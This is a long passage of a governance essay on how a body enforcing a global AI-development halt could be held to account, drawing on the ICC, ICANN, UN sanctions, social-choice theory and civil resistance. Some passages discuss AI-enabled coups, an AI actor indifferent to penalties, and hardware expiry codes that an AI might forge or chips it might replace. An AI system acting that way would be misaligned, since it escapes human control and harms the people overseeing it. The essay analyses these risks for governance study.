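The latest case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has 125 member countries and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It is separate from the International Court of Justice. The United States never ratified the ICC's treaty and objects that the court can still prosecute Americans for acts on a member's territory. It also objects to the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A halting actor that had never accepted a review body could similarly object that it had not consented, and that objection would have some merit.

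In February 2025 Trump issued an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, beginning with its chief prosecutor. By late November 2026 thirteen current and former staff were under sanctions, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). One of the sanctioned judges is Kimberly Prost, who reviewed requests to come off a sanctions list when she was the first UN Ombudsperson. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) describes closed bank accounts, rejected payments and lost access to digital services. Banks outside the United States often comply with the sanctions because they could lose access to the American banking system if they didn't.

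On October 9, 2026, the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*. The Treasury let the court's ordinary business continue under licences that expire on April 7, 2027, which gives the court's members six months to make an offer.

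Some members of the International Criminal Court are considering amending its treaty. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that diplomats have no concrete plan to do so and are unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for citizens of non-members. One idea is to exempt soldiers on international missions. Seven countries have announced in the past year that they will leave the court, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. On December 2 Ireland's attorney general, speaking for the European Union, told the members that it was ready to take every necessary measure to protect the court, but he announced none, according to EFE's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026).

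The court is still working. It opened the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, on November 30. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, citing the news site JusticeInfo, reports that the court has also moved from Microsoft's software to open-source programs and paid its staff part of their salaries in advance. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* reports that Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the European Central Bank to give the court a bank account.

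Many of these weaknesses are more practical than legal. A body reviewing a halt would need a bank, an office and a few years' money in reserve, preferably in places the actor could not reach. It would also need computers to test disputed optimisers, but the actor would have a say over who gets large numbers of chips. If the actor were the only source of advanced AI, the reviewers might have to use its models to check its claims. They should at least own their hardware before the halt begins.

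### How ICANN tied its own hands

A monopolist sometimes accepts review. ICANN, a California non-profit that runs the internet's naming system, decides which endings web addresses may have, such as .com or .org. Nearly every network follows its list, so a company that wants a new ending has nowhere else to apply.

In 2004 the company ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a web address ending for pornography sites. The next year ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract. Conservative groups then sent thousands of protests to the US Commerce Department, which supervised ICANN under contract, and the department asked for a delay. Several other governments also objected. The board turned .xxx down in 2006 and again in 2007.

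ICANN's bylaws let applicants ask independent arbitrators to review its decisions. ICM, whose application for the .xxx domain ICANN had rejected, asked for a review in 2008, and its case was the first to reach a ruling. In February 2010 the panel decided by two votes to one that ICANN had broken its promise to apply its published policies neutrally and fairly. The panel also found that its ruling was only advisory, so ICANN could have ignored it. But the board approved .xxx in March 2011, even though some governments still objected.

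ICANN's reviews became binding a few years later as part of a bargain. In 2014 the US government offered to give up its supervision of ICANN if the companies, engineers and users who take part in it could agree on a replacement. Many of them didn't trust the board without a supervisor and insisted on stronger checks first. New bylaws took effect on October 1, 2016, just after the government's contract expired. They make the arbitrators' decisions binding, and the winner of a case can ask any court with jurisdiction over ICANN to enforce the decision. Groups representing users, registries and governments can also act together to reject the budget or remove the whole board.

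Even with binding review, a dispute with ICANN can take years and end in a decision against the challenger. In November 2018 the company Afilias challenged ICANN's handling of a contested auction for .web. In May 2021 the arbitrators found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by putting off deciding whether the winning bidder had broken the rules. They left that decision to ICANN's board, which in 2023 decided in the winning bidder's favour.

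ICANN accepted all this because it wanted independence from Washington, which it could not simply take. It was also subject to the California courts, and it would lose its monopoly if enough networks chose to follow another list. An actor that enforced a halt with missiles would not depend on voluntary cooperation in that way. The timing of ICANN's concessions may be easier to repeat. A coalition asking a hundred countries to register their chips would be in a position similar to ICANN's in 2014, and those countries could ask for binding review in return.

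### What the actor would still need

After the halt begins, the means of pressure depend on who the actor is.

| Pressure | State | Coalition | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chips, money and staff | Partly, until it can supply itself | Yes, because members supply them | Yes, especially staff | Chips and electricity, while people control them |
| Domestic courts | Yes, mostly for people at home | Through the members that enforce its rules | Yes, while the government is stronger | Only through its operator |
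| Reputation | If it wants allies or has voters | Yes, because members can leave | If it has customers | Only if it needs people's cooperation |
| Lapsing mandates | Through its legislature | Yes | Through its licence | Only if its hardware stops without renewal |

Staff can quickly force a company to change course. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the board was supposed to restrain the company, so the employees defeated a check on it. Staff might also use their power to defeat a reviewer's ruling that threatened their project or their pay. They would have less power over an actor that gave most of their work to AI systems.

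Chips give some countries unusual leverage that others, such as Kenya, lack. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, so an actor that wanted new chips would need Dutch cooperation until it could build such machines itself. Rich countries also have more financial leverage. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay most of the country's overdue UN contributions only if the UN met a list of conditions, including a smaller American share of the budget. The poorest members could not have applied such pressure, because their contributions are tiny.

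Shutting out the actor's inspectors would be a poor way for member governments to enforce a ruling. A government that did so in protest would look just like one with something to hide, and a laboratory might train a forbidden model while the inspectors were shut out. Members would do better to withhold things that matter less to safety. They could, for example, pay their yearly contributions into a fund that released the money only when the review body confirmed that the actor had carried out the body's rulings.

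National courts can help, but they mostly protect people at home. Prost and two other ICC judges sued the Trump administration in New York in June 2026. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that on November 23 Judge Jesse Furman declined to block the sanctions against them. He called the sanctions a sharp break with American tradition but said his court was "not free to second-guess" them. He let the judges' claim that Rubio had acted arbitrarily go ahead.

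On the same day he ruled that the Constitution protects the speech of people who give evidence to the court, and he permanently barred the government from punishing them, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*. If an American halting actor imposed sanctions on the head of the Nairobi team, she might lose in the same way, but an American lawyer could still argue her case.

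Writing the review body's authority into national law beforehand would help. After the Nicaragua judgment, Americans living in Nicaragua asked the US courts to stop the funding of the Contras. An appeals court refused in 1988, partly because an act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. If Congress had passed a law telling judges to enforce the review body's rulings, they could do so, at least until Congress repealed it. A coalition is more exposed to court rulings because it depends on the courts of many countries. European courts, for example, twice struck down the EU measures that applied the Security Council's sanctions to Yassin Kadi.

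Pettit observes that states make commitments and invite others to rely on them, so they are open to complaint when they break them. An actor that had publicly promised to obey rulings would therefore damage its reputation more by ignoring one than an actor that had promised nothing. The consequences would still depend on how others responded. Eight American allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, jointly protested when the United States announced its sanctions on the ICC, but the sanctions stayed. An AI system that did not need anyone's trust would have even less reason to care about its reputation.

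### Powers that expire

The last source of pressure is a mandate that ends unless somebody renews it. Without an end date, whoever likes the current rule can keep it by doing nothing. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council imposed trade sanctions with no end date. Ending them took a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so most of them lasted almost thirteen years, although France and Russia had long wanted to ease them. In 2000, the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lapsed on time.

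An expiry date can also force a change in the rules. The US government had used part of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the September 11 attacks, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. That part lapsed on June 1, 2015, because the Senate had not renewed it. The next day Congress restored the power in a narrower form that ended the bulk collection. The deadline would probably have achieved little if Edward Snowden, a government contractor, had not revealed the programme two years earlier. Legislators had renewed the power several times when few people knew how officials were using it.

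The actor's discretion could expire this way, but letting the halt itself expire would be reckless, since a quarrel over an unrelated matter might then legalise a lethal training run. Unless most members renewed the actor's mandate every five years, it would lose the power to add new limits or use force without prior review, and a different body would take over permits. The existing limits would stay, so the public would still be protected. The risk of losing these powers would give the actor a reason to obey rulings in the years before a vote. The arrangement fails if the actor can carry on without a mandate, as a state with enough weapons might.

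If the actor is an AI system, engineers might have to build the expiry date into its hardware, using chips that stop working unless outsiders supply a new code each month. This comes close to requiring several parties' consent before the actor can do anything. That is a different kind of check from a challenge, because those parties could refuse without showing that any decision was wrong. The expiry date would hold only if the system couldn't forge the codes or replace the chips.

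### Telling a working channel from a show

A halting actor might be happy to have a review body that changed nothing, because handling many complaints would make the actor look accountable. Outsiders would need some way to notice that the body had no effect.

The rate at which the body reverses decisions is easy to misread, although it is the natural place to start. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government wiretap requests in secret, rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 between 1979 and 2012. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge replied that, by the court's count, its questions had led to substantial changes in about a quarter of requests over three months. Both figures could be accurate, but the files were secret, so outsiders could not judge how much the changes mattered.

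A high reversal rate is ambiguous too. The UN Ombudsperson's petitioners have won more than two-thirds of their cases, which shows that the office has some effect, but nobody knows how many wrongly listed people never applied. In a halt, a review body could estimate the number of uncorrected mistakes by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the actor refuses 1,000 projects, 50 applicants appeal and 20 win, a reversal rate of 40 per cent. If the experts' sample suggests that 15 per cent of the other 950 refusals were also wrong, then about 142 mistakes went uncorrected, and appeals corrected about one in eight of all the mistakes.

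Speed is easier to measure, but the useful figure is how many winners could still use what they had won. ICM got its contract seven years after it applied, and few university projects would survive that long. The measurement should also continue until the actor has carried out the ruling. WTO panels kept issuing rulings after 2019, so a count of decisions would have made the system look fairly healthy even though losers were appealing to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear them. The ICC's warrant for Netanyahu has been outstanding since 2024, and the court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN General Assembly that it cannot execute warrants without states' help, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*.

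It also matters whether rulings change rules. If forty hospitals win the same appeal against the same limit and the limit stays where it is, the actor is giving relief to the hospitals that complain instead of treating them all properly. Appeals of the same kind should become rarer after the first few succeed. The figures should also be broken down by the type of decision overturned. A body might reverse hundreds of refused permits but never a threshold, a strike or the actor's use of its own AI. The Nairobi team would then have a real way to challenge decisions, but a country whose data centre the actor had bombed would not.

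The actor should not compile these figures, and the reviewers have an incentive to overstate how much they do. National audit offices could compile them instead, ideally from countries that have lost cases as well as countries that have won them.

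## Whether humanity as a whole can be a challenger

An actor that has halted AI development might find it harder to ignore a ruling won by all of humanity than one won by a single university, or even by fifty countries. People who say that humanity should be able to challenge a halt may mean that each person could do so separately, or that humanity could do so as a single body.

Letting everyone complain separately would mostly take money and staff. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights received about 64,000 new complaints from a population of roughly 800 million. At that rate, the whole world would send a review body about 650,000 a year. The body would have to be very large, but national courts together handle far more cases than that.

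Individual complaints work well when someone claims that an inspector misread her file, because a reviewer can check the file. They work badly when she claims that the danger has passed and the halt should end, because millions of other people may think the opposite and no fact about her own case can settle the question.

Lefkowitz argues that people in different countries owe one another a common set of rules, and so have to decide together, only if they can't treat one another fairly by keeping their activities apart. Two countries that disagree about trade rules can simply trade less. No country can avoid the others' carbon emissions, and Lefkowitz thinks climate policy may be one of very few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. A training run that might kill everyone would be another, because no country could avoid the risk by keeping to itself.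 He would add that people who want different answers can still have an equal stake in the question. But it is harder to accept that a patient with two years to live has the same stake as her healthy neighbour, because she has more to lose from a long halt.

### How a group comes to have a view

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out when a group of people counts as an agent in its own right. The conditions are roughly the same as for a person. The group must form judgements about the world, have purposes and act on them, and its judgements must fit together well enough for others to argue with it. A company or a court can meet these conditions, but a crowd of shoppers can't, although together they affect prices.

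Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgements. Suppose everyone in the world votes on whether to continue a halt, and everyone agrees that it should continue only if the danger persists and the halt is the mildest remedy that would work. One third, the supporters, think both conditions hold. Another third, the reformers, think the danger persists but that licensing would deal with it. The last third, the sceptics, think the danger has passed, but agree that nothing milder than a halt would have worked.

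| Voters | Does the danger persist? | Is the halt the mildest remedy? | Should the halt continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters (one third) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reformers (one third) | Yes | No | No |
| Sceptics (one third) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of humanity could accept each premise of an argument while two-thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them, even if each person's views are consistent. If these people brought a challenge together, the halting actor could cite their own majority views against them.

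Suppose the case for the halt needs a third premise, that this actor is fit to run it, and each third of humanity rejects a different premise. A two-to-one majority would then accept each premise, even though no one thought the halt should continue.

A majority can easily accept each premise without a majority accepting both. If 60 per cent of people accept each of two premises, and their answers are unrelated, only 36 per cent accept both. Still assuming unrelated answers, the conflict appears whenever support for each premise lies between 50 and about 71 per cent. In practice it would arise less often, because people who trust the actor would probably accept both premises and people who distrust the actor would reject both.

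List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions, count everyone equally, settle each question only by the votes on that question and by the same rule as all the others, and always give a full and consistent set of answers.

Humanity could give up one of these requirements. It could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but this would continue the halt even though two-thirds of people want it to end. The reformers would also have a motive to lie. If they all claimed to think the danger had passed, the premise that it remains would get only a third of the votes and the halt would end. Humanity could instead vote only on the halt itself and end it, but it would then lack the consistent reasons that a challenge depends on.

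A committee that notices the clash can persuade a member to change their mind on one of the three questions, but eight billion people can't do this without handing the job to a smaller body.

Pettit does not think that even the citizens of a democracy form a group agent. As he and the political theorist Frank Lovett point out in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019), nothing reliably keeps the citizens' judgements consistent or coordinates their efforts. Pettit can treat each people as a corporate body in world affairs because it acts through a state, which is a group agent, but humanity has no state to act through.

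Lovett and Pettit think that citizens can still be a team, which is looser than a group agent. People who boycott a company are a team. They deliberately act together for one purpose, but they have no settled way of deciding what to do about anything else. If humanity could at least be a team, it would not need to be a group agent to challenge a halting actor.

### The missing public

A team has to recognise a shared complaint. Pettit's public reasons, the considerations everyone accepts as relevant, could give humanity the terms to state one. But Pettit says people must also expect one another to accept these considerations, expect others to expect this, and so on. Neither Pettit nor the philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks there is yet a worldwide public discussion that could produce such reasons.

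Christiano thinks the world is a political community in a thin sense. Christiano (2016), *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, lists a few aims that nearly all states have accepted, such as keeping the peace, preventing the worst human rights abuses and avoiding environmental disaster. Preventing an AI catastrophe would fit easily on that list. But he concedes that most citizens give too little attention to what their governments do abroad, and he thinks that attempting a global federal state now, or even in the next couple of centuries, would be self-defeating.

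He argues that the main obstacle to joining many countries into one accountable system is the enormous amount of information anyone would need to do it, rather than selfishness. If he is right, AI might help, since machine translation already lets a student in Nairobi argue with an engineer in Shenzhen. But the halting actor might own the best translation systems and decide which arguments reach whom.

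Until there is such a public, Christiano leaves decisions to agreements among states and gives each state a limited right to refuse. A state may refuse for a reason that reasonable people could hold, if it offers some other workable plan. It may not refuse in order to enjoy the benefits while others bear the burdens, or because of a belief that 97 per cent of well-informed scientists reject. If it does, other states may pressure it, or perhaps even coerce it.

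Experts disagree far more about the danger of AI than about whether people are warming the climate, so under this rule many countries could reasonably refuse to join a halt. But Christiano also calls a refusal unreasonable if it would defeat the shared aim, as when some drivers adopt their own rules of the road. A single country that kept training ever larger models might defeat the aim of a halt. He says the community of states must judge such cases, so a dissenting country would have to argue its case to the governments that want it to join.

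### Three kind masters

Even if humanity overcame these obstacles and could act together, that power could itself be a problem. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any group able to restrain a government can also oppress a person.

Simpson starts from Pettit's claim that people are free under a state only if they can resist it, by revolution as a last resort. No individual has that power, but people have it collectively, just as people on a beach can form a human chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone.

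He then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. All three are kind and leave him alone. The slave would still be wise to flatter them, since he depends on their staying kind. Pettit's theory holds that a person who depends on someone else's kindness is not free. So the three masters dominate the slave, although none of them could hurt him alone and they have not planned to do it together.

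Everyone, including generals and presidents, lives among people who could gang up on them in this way. Simpson concludes that Pettit faces a dilemma. If people have power merely because they could act together, then citizens can control their state, but together they also dominate each individual citizen. If being able to act together isn't enough to give them power, they dominate nobody, but the state dominates them. Either way, no one is free in Pettit's sense. Simpson's own solution is an older republican idea, that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

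Lovett and Pettit answer that people need more than numbers to be able to combine. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully together. But even if two of them want to, they can't do it as a pair unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Asking around would be risky in a decent society. Without that shared knowledge and plan, the two are only a potential team, and she has no reason to fear them as a pair.

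Some groups do meet these conditions, and Lovett and Pettit call them capable teams. For example, white customers in a café in the segregated American South all knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They therefore dominated Black customers even on days when nobody was told to leave.

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) model this as a game in which two people can block a third person's choice, but only if both take part. Suppose taking part lowers each person's payoff by 1 and success raises it by 4. If both act, each gains 3. If only one acts, that person loses 1 and achieves nothing. Acting is therefore worthwhile only for someone who thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will act too. If each is sure the other won't act, neither has reason to act, however much malice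 they feel toward the third person. So although they could block the choice together, they lack the ability to do so in any sense that matters.

Both replies explain how citizens could resist a government without threatening one another. Lovett and Pettit think that campaign groups, a divided government and memories of past protests let everyone expect support if the government breaks the constitution, whereas anyone who tried to rouse the same people against a random neighbour would meet with disapproval. Simpson responded in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

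The replies seem right about joggers and cafés. They also show that people have to build popular control, since it disappears when a government frightens citizens enough or when citizens stop caring.

### When the coalition is everyone

To challenge a halting actor as a team, billions of people would need to expect one another to respond to the same event in the same way. They might do so if the founding treaty specified the event and the response. It could say that if the actor ignored a ruling for ninety days, every member would stop its payments and every port would stop handling the actor's non-food cargo. A docker in Mombasa would then know what to do and have some reason to think that dockers in Santos were doing it too.

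Lovett and Pettit's reassurance about individuals is weaker here because their democracy is organised to restrain officials rather than to pursue private people. Humanity under a halt would be organised to find and stop the people who build forbidden AI. It would be common knowledge that anyone who reported a suspicious laboratory could expect help. After a serious accident, the fear that made people vigilant might also turn them against researchers who had done nothing wrong.

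Such researchers would have nobody outside to turn to. Someone whose neighbours threaten her can call the police, and someone whose government threatens her can sometimes flee abroad. The Tasmanian minority lost every vote at home but won by appealing to an outside standard. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but if every state enforced the halt and agreed about a person, no state would be left to offer it. Lovett and Pettit set aside how international institutions might control states, so their argument does not cover this case.

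Ingham and Lovett end with a related difficulty, that popular control transfers discretion from officials to a majority instead of removing it. If a majority of humanity could direct the halting actor, that majority might forbid a treatment that only a few million patients need.

Simpson's conclusion therefore looks more persuasive for humanity than for a single country. Rules can still help, for instance by giving an accused researcher a hearing before judges whom no majority can remove. But if nearly everyone wanted to ignore those judges, only their own sense of fairness would stop them. Outsiders could challenge a smaller coalition, which is one reason to want some capable countries to stay out of the institutions that enforce a halt, even if they accept the halt's limits.

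### Bodies that speak in humanity's name

In practice somebody has to speak for humanity, and the obvious candidate is the United Nations General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each. Unlike humanity as a whole, it has rules for reaching decisions and can correct itself later. But an actor can ignore even a clear decision, as Russia did after the Assembly voted 141 to 5 in March 2022 to demand that it withdraw from Ukraine.

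The Assembly also represents people unevenly. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, and the 129 smallest members, which could form a two-thirds majority, have only about 8 per cent of the world's population. Many delegates represent unelected governments. Even elected governments usually present only the view of their domestic majority, as Lefkowitz observes about negotiations between states. He thinks a directly elected world body might give more voice to people who are outnumbered at home.

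In 2021 researchers and campaigners chose people by lot for the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. A computer picked 100 points on the globe, favouring places where more people live. Local organisations near each point recruited candidates, and a lottery selected 100 people who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change. They met online for 68 hours, many with an interpreter, and wrote a declaration. Organisers presented a first version at the climate summit in Glasgow that November, where governments had no duty to reply.

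A body like this could notice that its answers clash and think again, which eight billion voters can't do. Pettit has called such representation "indicative", because a fair sample's decision is evidence of what everyone would decide in the same conditions. But the evidence is rough. With 100 members, a 50–50 split in the sample could easily mean 40 or 60 per cent support worldwide, and each member would stand for about 80 million people. About half of all purely random draws of that size would include no Kenyans. A thousand members would reduce both problems, but would cost ten times as much in interpreters and internet connections.

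People who were not chosen would also need a reason to accept the result. A country that holds a citizens' assembly usually has a parliament that can take up its advice, or a referendum to approve it. A world assembly would have neither, so it might work best in a narrower role. It could have the right to put questions to the review body, including whether the halt should continue, and to receive a reasoned answer by a fixed date. People could accept that role without believing that the assembly's 100 or 1,000 members spoke for all of humanity.

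The most successful recent attempt to speak for everyone began in 2019, when 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific started a campaign to have the International Court of Justice rule on what states owe one another over climate change. Students can't put questions to the court, so they persuaded the government of Vanuatu to take up the campaign, and it gathered support from other states. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the request without a vote, with 132 states sponsoring it. In July 2025 the court held unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies, and that a state that breaches these duties may have to pay reparations.

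The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, although judges and campaigners anywhere can use it. The United States was already leaving the Paris climate agreement and continued to withdraw after the opinion. The Pacific Island students who campaigned for the opinion needed six years, a sympathetic government and a court that already existed, and nobody with the power to stop them tried very hard.

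People worried about a halt could copy the method before any halt begins. The General Assembly could ask the court what a state that stops others from developing AI would owe them, including whether it must give reasons and submit to review. A halting actor would plead survival, and an earlier opinion suggests the court might hesitate over that argument. In 1996, the court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not say whether that held when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided it.

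### Mass resistance

If courts and assemblies fail, people can refuse to cooperate. Pettit requires that people's influence be unconditioned, and meeting that requirement ultimately depends on their readiness to refuse.

The best-known evidence on whether popular resistance works is in Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Mainly peaceful campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, some of whom have relatives in the army or the civil service. In the Philippines in 1986, huge crowds in Manila protected soldiers who had turned against Ferdinand Marcos, other troops would not fire on the crowds, and Marcos fled within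 days.

People may choose peaceful methods more often where a government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for this, but it is hard to measure how close a government is to collapse.

The record has worsened since. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of peaceful campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Campaigns had also shrunk, from an average peak of about 2.7 per cent of the country's population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Chenoweth thinks that movements had come to rely too much on street protests and not enough on strikes, and that governments had learned to divide and outlast them.

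Chenoweth observed that almost no government survives once 3.5 per cent of its people are actively protesting. The finding describes people facing their own government. It has exceptions even there, including Bahrain in 2011, and nobody has tested it on a power in another country. For the whole world, 3.5 per cent would be nearly 290 million people. On February 15, 2003, perhaps ten million people in hundreds of cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq, and the invasion began five weeks later.

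People with little influence over a powerful actor usually need help from others who have more. East Timor resisted Indonesian occupation from 1975, and its independence movement won supporters among Indonesian students and in Western countries. In 1999, after the fall of President Suharto, 78.5 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence. Militias then burned much of the territory. The United States cut military ties with Indonesia, lenders threatened its finances, and an Australian-led force arrived with Indonesia's reluctant consent. A movement of all humanity would have no outside country to intervene for it. It would have to rely on people inside the halting actor, so a strike by the actor's engineers could matter more than a march of millions in Nairobi.

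Several writers argued in 2025 that AI could free rulers from depending on people's cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A strike is much less of a threat to a state that gets its income and its army from machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people to obey, some of whom refuse, but that a leader with loyal AI systems would not need their help.

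Nobody has observed this yet, so it is a forecast about systems more capable and more trusted than today's. Resisters could use AI too, though under a halt the actor's systems might be much better than theirs.

Surveillance could weaken resistance sooner, while the actor still needs people. In Ingham and Lovett's game, if the burden of taking part rises from 1 to 3, each person must be 75 per cent sure that the other will join before acting, up from 25 per cent. An actor that could identify organisers early would increase this burden for everyone and keep people from learning how many others agreed with them.

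The same model raises a further doubt if the actor is itself an AI system. Ingham and Lovett think citizens control officials if their likely response would deter every official except those whom everyone can reasonably ignore, such as the rare people who do not mind losing office or going to prison. An AI system might not mind those penalties, and people could not safely ignore that possibility. They would have to threaten something it did care about, or design it beforehand to stop when they withdrew their consent.

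### People who do not exist yet

A halt lasting decades would mostly affect people who had no part in starting it. They can't vote, sign a complaint or strike, but they have the most to lose if a careless developer kills everyone. They would also lose a great deal if a halt deprived them of safe and useful machines for centuries.

Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. The first commissioner criticised a plan for a new motorway near Newport, and the first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. Similar posts elsewhere have been fragile, and future people can't punish anyone for weakening or removing them. Israel's parliament let its commission for future generations lapse in 2006, when the first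 commissioner's term ended, and Hungary merged its independent commissioner into the general ombudsman's office at the start of 2012.

Young people can sometimes stand in for future generations. In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld part of a challenge by young complainants to the country's climate law. It reasoned that the law allowed so many emissions before 2030 that drastic cuts might be needed afterwards, which would restrict the complainants' freedom later in life. A twenty-year-old could make a similar argument against a halt that destroyed the knowledge needed to end it safely.

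It is much harder to say what a guardian for people who don't yet exist should want. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people might live if humanity settled other star systems. He concluded that, for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying that settlement by more than ten million years. A guardian who reasoned this way would vote to extend the halt whenever an extension made extinction even slightly less likely, however many living patients died waiting. Other philosophers deny that a person who is never born has lost anything, and a guardian who agreed with them might give more weight to a cure for the living.

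Derek Parfit's non-identity problem adds another complication. The length of a halt would affect who meets whom and when they have children. Someone born in 2090 after a long halt could not say that a shorter one would have been better for her, because in that case she would probably not have existed. A guardian therefore can't ask what a fixed set of future people would choose, since the decision helps determine who will exist.

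A guardian who could cite trillions of possible future lives would win nearly every comparison of harms, including the one that decides interim relief. A review body could reduce this problem by letting the guardian contest only irreversible decisions, such as destroying the last copies of safety research or approving a system that people could not switch off. The guardian would not need to guess how many people will live or what they will value, because an irreversible mistake would take the choice away from all of them.
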